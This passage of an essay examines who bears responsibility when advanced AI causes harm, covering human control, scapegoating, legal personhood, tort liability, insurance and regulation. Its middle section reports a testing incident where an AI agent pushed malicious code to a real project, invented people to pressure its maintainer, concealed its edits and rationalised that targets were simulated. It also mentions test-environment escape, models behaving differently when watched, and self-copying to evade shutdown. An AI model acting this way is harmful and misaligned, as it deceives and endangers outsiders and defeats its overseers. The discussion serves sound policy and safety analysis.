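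Of these replies, the one about risk holds up best when a system can do more than its makers foresaw. That reply depends on what the makers knew when they decided to build and run the system, when they still controlled whether it would exist.

### Meaningful human control

Another approach prevents gaps in responsibility by allowing only systems that remain under "meaningful human control", a phrase from debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it.

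*Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. A system tracks a reason only if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. A landmine fails this test because it explodes under a child just as it does under a soldier.

*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is suitably placed to bear moral responsibility for it. A landmine may well meet this condition, because the soldier who lays it knows what it does.

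Baum and colleagues emphasise a later distinction between proximal reasons, which are close to a particular action, and distal reasons, which are broader plans and values. A self-driving car may brake for every pedestrian and still fail to respond to its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. An AI agent can likewise follow every immediate instruction but fail to serve the purpose behind them.

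A superintelligence might track people's reasons better than any earlier machine, because it could understand them so well. Tracing would be much harder, because probably nobody would understand what the system could do. People could then get everything they wanted from it without being in control. If it stopped tracking their reasons, nobody would be able to notice or to answer for it.

### Moral crumple zones

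An organisation can appear to meet the tracing condition by naming a supervisor. Suppose a hospital makes a pharmacist approve every drug order its AI agent writes, and the agent writes 600 in an eight-hour shift. Even without breaks, the pharmacist has only 48 seconds for each order. When a wrong dose gets through, the hospital can truthfully say that a qualified person approved it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand at a height where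 they had little practice doing so. They made serious mistakes, but automation had helped make such mistakes likely.

The philosopher John Danaher points out that people want somebody to punish after a serious harm and may pick a scapegoat if no suitable person exists. A responsibility gap could therefore harm innocent people as well as letting others escape blame. A human supervisor of a superintelligence would be an obvious scapegoat, since she would have even less chance than the pharmacist of catching its mistakes.

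A supervisor with a difficult job can still be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors didn't charge Uber. She could have prevented the death by watching the road. But federal investigators also criticised Uber's weak safety culture, and it is hard to believe that nearly all the fault was hers. Whether a supervisor is a crumple zone depends on what she could realistically have done and who designed the job.

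### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, UK AISI tested seven models on a hacking challenge in which an agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. UK AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)).

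In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real harm. The agents' misconduct began on July 25. UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour.

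UK AISI had left the internet open and switched off Anthropic's filters against dangerous hacking to measure the most the models could do. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in 7 of the 10 runs where Mythos 5 had such instructions, it tried a route they prohibited. But UK AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly.

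During the incident, Mythos 5 stated that the people it was targeting were simulated. UK AISI's researchers later investigated whether this explained its behaviour (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They gave the model a summary of its work and restarted it in a simulation at the point where it was about to submit the code. They added facts to the summary suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

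With about four added facts, the model usually answered correctly, when the researchers asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When they let it continue working, it attacked anyway. With 16 added facts, it still attacked in every run they observed. After they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This is nearly a direct test of tracking. The researchers changed the most important reason for leaving the maintainer alone, and the model's answers changed but its actions didn't. The explicit order worked most of the time, so the model responded much better to an instruction than to the reason for it.

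The model also justified itself badly. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from signs that he used AI coding tools. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably to finish the task. Their evidence comes from simulations and relies heavily on the model's own answers and written reasoning, which nobody can fully verify.

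### Who knew, and who could have prevented it?

In its first public statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. This put the emphasis on the testing, but by the end of August the company was describing its own faults.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that summer's incidents partly to motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and notes that the company had described both tendencies in earlier system cards. Anthropic therefore knew about this kind of fault, even if it didn't foresee that the incidents would involve fake identities and a real maintainer.

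Anthropic also knew about problems in its training. In spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. It froze changes for about a month from April and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training and several public Claude models didn't misbehave as much. The experiment shows that bad training tasks can produce such behaviour. Anthropic suspects that they contributed to the real incidents, but it hasn't shown how much.

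UK AISI had more direct control, because it could have closed the internet connection, forbidden contact with outsiders or watched the runs as they happened. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

Switching off the hacking filters was a joint decision. Anthropic let a trusted tester turn them off, and UK AISI did so. This was reasonable because a test with the filters on would have measured the filters as well as the model. But neither organization replaced the filters with another adequate barrier. Anthropic concedes that its monitoring had overlooked outside evaluations in particular.

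| Party | What it knew or could have known | What it could have changed | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as developer | The model's two harmful tendencies and the faults in its training tasks | The training, and its conditions for outside tests | It let some faulty tasks through and asked too little of testers |
| UK AISI, as tester | That capable agents look for routes nobody intended | Internet access, instructions and live monitoring | It relied on an outdated judgement and on faulty instructions |
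| Both, for the disabled filters | That the model would have no filter against dangerous hacking | Anthropic could have refused, and UK AISI could have left the filters on | They didn't replace the filters with another reliable barrier |
| The maintainer | Nothing about the test | Whether to accept the code | Nowhere |
| Mythos 5 | Enough, in later simulations, to say that the attack would harm a real person | Its next action | Depends on whether a model can have duties |

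This looks like a case of many hands, with little or no responsibility gap. Nobody foresaw the exact events, and UK AISI writes that their severity surprised it. But each organisation knew enough to take a precaution that would have made the events much less likely. UK AISI seems most responsible for the model being able to reach real people, and Anthropic for the model being willing to attack them.

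Another experiment supports giving Anthropic a substantial share of the responsibility. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges with similar temptations. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and none for GPT-5.5. The models all faced the same test conditions, so those conditions can't explain the difference. But when GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles, so their low rates may partly reflect weaker abilities.

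Mythos 5.1, the next version, tried in only 0.3% of runs. Anthropic may have largely corrected the fault. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that newer models behave better because they detect that they are being tested. If they do, the developer would still have a duty to fix the model but would have lost an easy way to check whether it had.

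The maintainer nearly became a moral crumple zone. He was the last effective barrier in an experiment he had never heard of, and UK AISI describes the margin between failure and success in several cases as narrow. If he had accepted the code, his users might well have blamed him for carelessness before anyone discovered where it came from. As with the attack on Hugging Face that same month, the people at risk had no say in the test. UK AISI did work with GitHub, which hosts the project, to notify the users the model had dealt with.

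Some of the duties are now explicit. Anthropic asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to block the internet by default, check that tasks are solvable, state the limits as instructions, and monitor runs live. A tester who ignored this and had a similar accident could hardly claim not to have known the risk. UK AISI (2026) goes further, saying that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. That might be impossible with a superintelligence. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but a tester who couldn't contain a system could still refuse to run it.

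### Could the system itself answer?

If a person had invented several identities to trick a stranger into accepting malicious code, people would blame her without much discussion of her employer's duties first. Mythos 5 could also tell right from wrong in this case, at least in the sense that it answered correctly when the researchers asked.

When a reviewer pointed out problems in the code, the agent called them an "honest mistake" and tried to put the malicious part back, according to XenoSpectrum. People do this too, and they can be blameworthy because they knew better. Whether the same is true of Mythos 5 depends on whether it understood that the wrongness of the act was a reason not to do it, or only produced the words that usually follow such a challenge. Its answers can't settle this, and neither could the much better answers a superintelligence would presumably give, because it could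 give them whether or not it meant them.

It is also unclear who would be answering. Mythos 5 had the same weights in 43 separate runs and took no unsanctioned action in 34 of them. The run in which it attacked the maintainer is over, so an investigator who questions Mythos 5 today is talking to a new run with the same weights but no memory of the attack.

A superintelligence with a lasting memory and stable aims might be a better candidate for responsibility. If it understood moral reasons and could act on them, it might be truly responsible for what it did. That wouldn't excuse its developer, because two people can both be fully to blame for one harm, as when one hires the other to commit a crime.

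### AI that follows the law

The law could give AI systems duties without granting them rights or deciding whether they are moral agents. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two co-authors propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they would commit crimes for the people they work for. They want developers to design agents that follow orders only within the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government.

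One advantage of law-following AI is that many of the rules it needs already exist. People disagree about ethics, but legislatures and courts have spent centuries deciding what to prohibit, and current models can read and apply ordinary legal language. An army of law-following AI agents would also refuse to carry out an illegal coup, unlike one that obeyed every order. Courts could judge an agent's conduct against the law even if they couldn't understand its reasoning.

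Requiring AI agents to obey the law has fairly serious weaknesses. Whoever can change the law can change what the agents will do, so a leader who controlled the legislature could make a coup legal. Laws differ between countries and often depend on a person's intention, which may have no clear counterpart in a machine. Many laws also work because people don't exploit every loophole, and a superintelligence could find loopholes that no lawyer had noticed.

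Attacking a real person's software project is illegal in most countries, but the Mythos 5 incident suggests that an agent sincerely trying to obey the law could still do it if it had persuaded itself that the project was simulated. Legal duties therefore depend on the agent judging the facts honestly, which the law can't ensure.

Even with these problems, a duty to follow the law seems worth building in, because it would rule out many of the worst actions while people argued about the rest.

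### Legal personhood

A legal person is anything that can have its own legal rights and duties. Companies are legal persons, so an entity doesn't need feelings to qualify. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the Commission didn't adopt the idea. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI.

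Legal personhood for an AI system would give victims a single defendant, so they wouldn't have to work out which of many companies was at fault. It might also suit a system whose developer no longer exists, or one that has copied itself to computers whose owners won't come forward. If some AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, personhood would also be a way to protect them.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that legal personhood for AI would mostly protect people who wanted to avoid responsibility. A developer could assign its riskiest work to an AI "person" with almost no money. Victims would sue the AI and collect nothing, and the developer would claim that the AI had acted on its own. A company can do something similar with a subsidiary, but a court can sometimes punish the subsidiary's human directors.

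If a superintelligence became a legal person, its rights would be a bigger worry than its duties. Legal persons can own property, hire people and go to court, so it could buy its own data centre and hire excellent lawyers to seek an injunction against anyone who tried to switch it off. Lawmakers could grant it a narrower status, such as one that lets it be sued but not own anything. That would avoid most of the danger, but it would add little for victims who could already sue a solvent developer.

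### Sanctions a machine would care about

The threat of deletion or retraining gives a model a reason to behave only if the model wants to avoid them. Retraining an indifferent model may still change what it does next time, but it does so by altering the model, without giving it a reason to behave.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that an AI system whose aims conflict with people's currently has little to gain from cooperating, because people could switch it off at any time. They suggest letting advanced systems own property, make contracts and sue, which they argue would give the systems more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them. A system that broke an agreement could then lose money and future business, much as a company does.

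This might work for systems roughly as powerful as people, since each side would have something the other couldn't easily take. A superintelligence might be able to take what it wanted, and it would need human partners less.

Deterrence also depends on detection. A fine deters a wrongdoer that weighs costs and benefits only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. If the gain is £1 million and the chance of detection is 50%, any fine above £2 million is enough. If a superintelligence could reduce that chance to one in 10,000, the fine would have to exceed £10 billion, and the system would also need to own that much.

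## Can liability and insurance cover the harm?

A court can make a company pay for harm even if nobody there was morally to blame. The payment compensates the victim, and the prospect of paying gives other companies a reason to be careful. But this works only if the victim can prove her case and the company can afford to pay, and a superintelligence could make both much less likely.

### One accident, three kinds of claim

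Suppose a food warehouse buys an AI agent to run its cooling system, which contains ammonia, and tells the agent to save electricity. The agent switches off a fan and the leak alarm wired to it. Ammonia escapes, and Maria, who lives next door, suffers lung damage that costs her $2 million. She had no contract with the warehouse or the agent's developer, so she would sue under tort law, which covers most private claims for harm other than breach of contract.

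If she sues the developer for *negligence*, she has to prove that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that she would need to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the leak. Under current American law, not building the agent at all doesn't count as one. She might have a stronger case against the warehouse, since any engineer could testify that an ammonia alarm should have its own power supply.

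*Product liability* depends on the condition of the product, so Maria would have to prove that the agent was defective when the developer sold it and that the defect caused the leak. In many American states she would also have to show that a safer design was practical, which brings back much of the difficulty of proving negligence.

*Strict liability* applies even without carelessness or a defect. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a neighbour who keeps a pet tiger and a blaster whose dynamite sends rubble flying. Both must pay for the injuries they cause, however careful they were, because courts regard what they do as abnormally dangerous. Maria would have to persuade a judge that training or selling the agent is also abnormally dangerous, and then prove that the agent caused the leak.

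An activity is abnormally dangerous only if it is uncommon and carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A cooling agent probably wouldn't qualify. Frontier models are more likely to, and after the attack on Hugging Face, Porcaro (2026) argued for treating them this way in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. Developers could reply that AI is now common, though very few companies train frontier models. The attack would have been a difficult first case because it caused no physical harm.

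Maria at least wouldn't have to work out how much each company contributed to the harm. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview, Weil says that most states let a victim collect the full amount from any one of several liable companies, and that the companies can then split the bill among themselves.

### When nobody can explain the agent

Maria's lawyers could probably prove from the logs that the agent switched off the fan. But they couldn't find out why from its weights, so they might be unable to say what the developer should have done differently.

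Courts don't always need that explanation. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from the circumstances alone. The inference works because a carefully made car normally stops at red lights. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the possibility that reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from AI agents. If even careful developers have such accidents, an accident is no longer good evidence of carelessness, and the unpredictability that makes an agent dangerous would help its developer in court.

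The inference would be even weaker for a superintelligence. If one gave a thousand investors advice that looked sensible in each case but collectively caused a bank to fail, nobody could point to the mistake, and the depositors might not know that an AI system was involved. Strict liability wouldn't help them much, because they would still have to link their losses to the system.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with reservations, as the most general and flexible claim in tort law. A jury can consider what the developer knew and decided, even if no expert can explain the model. Maria would have a strong case if the developer's emails showed that it sold the agent after seeing it switch off alarms in tests.

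A 2025 California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

### Europe's new product rules

The EU is about to make claims like Maria's easier. It updated its 1985 rules on defective products in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it will apply to products that reach the market after that date.

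The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it wasn't careless. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, as long as the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

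These presumptions deal quite well with the black-box problem. But the directive covers death, injury and damage to private property or data, not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it wouldn't help customers whose AI agent loses their money, a loss that JPMorgan leaves the customer to bear.

A manufacturer can also avoid paying by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A superintelligence's most dangerous flaws might be the ones no existing test could find, so this defence could defeat the purpose of the rule. The directive allows countries to remove the defence for particular kinds of product, and frontier AI seems an obvious candidate.

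The directive doesn't cover a model that escapes before its developer puts it on the market, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people sue over carelessness by letting courts order disclosure and presume a causal link. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who supports a new law, discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal.

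*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament was divided on the idea in October. A Green member who wanted new rules said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

### American lawsuits and bills

Hugging Face decided not to sue OpenAI for now over the attack, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. But in September an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's unfair competition law. The group argues that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct, and that it disabled their hacking safeguards and gave them tasks they couldn't solve as intended. It wants a court order to prevent more unauthorised access.

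In its own lawsuit, filed in November, California asks a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Hugging Face's losses seem to have been small, so an order to give up profits could be a far stronger deterrent than compensation.

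American courts haven't settled whether AI software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app after her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will rule on the question in that case.

Several proposals in Congress would make developers easier to sue:

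- The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Its grounds include defective design and failure to warn (Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*).
- The AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable when their agents hack other people's systems (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
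- The CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).
- The Trump America AI Act, another draft, would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026)).

Congress hasn't passed any of these proposals. Even a federal law that overrode state safety rules might still allow ordinary lawsuits, as Hujber reports the draft Great American AI Act would.

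All of these laws and bills assume that the victim can find somebody to sue. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) observes that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. He imagines an agent that copies itself to a rented server and pays the bills from a digital wallet that only it controls. Nobody has documented such a case, but he sees no technical obstacle. The developer would still be a possible defendant if investigators could identify the model, but that would be difficult if the agent had started from a model that anyone could download and alter.

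### A company that can't pay

Even a victim who wins in court may not collect, because the company may be judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. In *The judgment proof problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed how this affects safety.

Suppose a $5 million precaution would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of $100 billion in harm. It would prevent $100 million in harm on average, so it is well worth the price. But a company with $2 billion in assets can't lose more than $2 billion. Skipping the precaution would therefore cost the company only $2 million on average, which is less than the precaution costs.

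| Company's assets | What it expects to pay without the precaution | Does it spend the $5 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2 million | No |
| $5 billion | $5 million | It gains nothing either way |
| $20 billion | $20 million | Yes |
| $100 billion | $100 million | Yes |

The company with $20 billion makes the right choice here, even though it could pay for only a fifth of the damage. But it would turn down a $50 million precaution that was also worth buying.

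Shavell (2005) shows that people who can't pay for the harm they might cause also engage in dangerous activities too often. A possible remedy is to bar anyone with too few assets from the activity. Investors value the leading AI developers at hundreds of billions of dollars, but much of that value is expected future profit that would disappear after a disaster, so a developer could pass such a test and still be unable to pay for the harm.

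The company could buy insurance, but it has little reason to. At a fair price, insuring the whole $100 billion would cost $100 million, and 98% of that would cover harm the company would not have to pay for if it were uninsured. Shavell concluded in 1986 that such companies may rationally buy too little insurance or none.

### Harm that leaves no court

Nobody can sue after human extinction or a disaster that destroys the courts. A disaster that killed a million people might leave the courts working, but no company or insurer could pay the damages. In the interview, Weil imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world, which is a good bet for the company but a terrible one for everybody else.

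Weil wants courts to charge companies for such risks earlier, when a smaller incident reveals them. They would use punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's loss. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* sets out his formula:

punitive damages = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from risks too large to insure. C_P is this victim's loss, and C_T is the total loss the developer should expect from all the smaller incidents that victims could sue over. E_P measures how much the uninsurable risk falls when the developer takes precautions against this kind of injury, and E_A is the average of that measure across all the smaller incidents.

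Suppose Maria's cooling agent also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm, so N is $100 million. The developer should expect $10 million in losses from smaller incidents, and Maria's $2 million loss is a fifth of that. If her accident is typical, she gets a fifth of N, or $20 million, in punitive damages. If preventing leaks like hers would do only a fifth as much as usual to prevent the catastrophe, she gets $4 million instead.

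Across all such cases, the developer can expect to pay about $100 million in punitive damages. Even the company with $2 billion could afford each payment, so the precaution would be well worth its $5 million cost.

N is hard to estimate. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people adds $80 billion to N. If the defence's expert thinks the chance is one in a billion, the risk adds only $80 million. Weil replies that juries don't need to be accurate in each case as long as they aren't biased on average, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. He also thinks regulators face a harder task, since they must estimate the risk and then decide which precautions to require.

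Those are good replies for moderate risks. But when estimates differ a thousandfold, one award could ruin a careful company while another let a reckless one off. Under the higher estimate, the smaller company would again be unable to pay, because Maria's fifth of $80 billion would be $16 billion, eight times what the company owns.

American law is another obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil acknowledges that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't happen. The Supreme Court has also indicated that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional, and Maria's $20 million is ten times her compensation. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt his scheme. A statute could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it couldn't simply abolish the constitutional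 limit.

Weil's scheme might also discourage companies from disclosing near misses. OpenAI published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack, and might have published much less if each admission had increased its punitive damages. Weil acknowledges a related problem, that companies might work hard to prevent small incidents without reducing the larger danger. The last part of his formula addresses this with lower damages for incidents that have little to do with catastrophe, but it doesn't stop companies from hiding incidents. Lawmakers could reduce the damages for companies that report incidents promptly and increase them for companies that conceal them.

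The most serious objection for superintelligence is that there may be no smaller incidents before a catastrophe. LawAI, a legal research institute, concedes in a post that liability handles uninsurable risks poorly if warning shots are unlikely. If a system behaved well until nobody could stop it, courts would never have the chance to award punitive damages. LawAI adds that courts couldn't sensibly hold a leading company responsible for pushing its rivals to move faster and take less care.

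### Insurance on the nuclear model

Nuclear power has faced a similar problem since the 1950s, when American utilities didn't want to build reactors without affordable insurance. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the act clarified and channelled liability, made insurance compulsory and provided a government backstop for losses above the private cover.

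Channelling means directing all claims to one party, so that victims don't have to sue every supplier. In many countries the law makes only a nuclear plant's operator liable. The American system has much the same effect, because the operator's insurance pays whoever is found liable.

Each American nuclear plant now carries about $500 million of private insurance from a pool of insurers that share the risk. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, which raises the total to roughly $16 billion. This arrangement has replaced the government's original promise to pay up to $500 million. The Price-Anderson Act caps liability at that $16 billion total, so if the damage exceeded it, Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

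*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for frontier AI. Developers alone would be liable for events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. They would have to carry insurance and to pay, up to a limit, even if no one proved they were careless. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers, advise them on preventing losses and lobby for stricter regulation. He doesn't regard this as a substitute for regulation.

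*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that nuclear insurers work hard to price each reactor site accurately, and that the business has been profitable. But policy limits protect insurers from the worst losses, which can far exceed the cover. Japanese law required ¥120 billion of cover for a nuclear site, and the operator of Fukushima has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation since the 2011 disaster, largely with government-backed financing.

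The nuclear model would be harder to apply to AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each kind requires. Pooling also works best when accidents are independent. More than 90 American reactors contribute to the nuclear pool, and they are very unlikely to melt down together. But there are only a few frontier AI developers, and the same flaw could make thousands of copies of one model fail on the same day. An article in Lawfare proposes making frontier companies share the losses that one of them can't pay, which would at least give them a reason to watch each other.

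Insurers have been cautious so far. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from the policies they sell to companies. From January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI. But in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling specialist cover, through the start-up Armilla, against claims arising from AI tools that perform badly.

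Business insurance policies are designed for ordinary losses. OpenAI reportedly had at most about $300 million of cover for AI risks in 2025, compared with the $16 billion available for a nuclear accident. After the attack on Hugging Face, the law firm Vorys advised clients to check their cyber, professional and directors' policies for gaps.

### Payment or permission

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be the main way of governing frontier AI. He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. He argues that developers know more about their systems than any government does, so a regulator might require useless precautions and miss useful ones. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to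 find the right precautions itself.

Economists have long argued that liability suits harm that companies understand better than officials do, while regulation suits harm that companies can't pay for or that victims can't sue over. Most accidents with AI agents probably belong in the first group, but a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence clearly belongs in the second. The case for liability would also be weaker if the developer didn't understand the system either.

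Rules that require approval in advance don't depend on anyone surviving to sue. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment (Reason, 2025). In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Their draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

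Approval would rely on the same imperfect tests as other safeguards, and Weil is right that officials could get it wrong. He also accepts that liability can't help if a developer sincerely and reasonably believes a system is safe and it kills everyone, though he thinks only a ban could prevent that. But under a licensing rule like the one for new drugs, officials could refuse approval just because the evidence of safety was weak. That seems a better rule for irreversible harm than relying on lawsuits afterwards.

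Weil's own proposal is closer to this than it first appears. A regulator would decide how much insurance a system needs, based on the worst harm it could do, and the developer could deploy it only after finding an insurer. Weil says policies currently tend to stop at around $10 billion, which at $10 million a life would cover about 1,000 deaths. If the regulator required no more than that, nearly all the harm from a catastrophe would be uninsured. If it required cover for the worst harm a superintelligence could do, no insurer could sell the policy, so the developer could not deploy the system.
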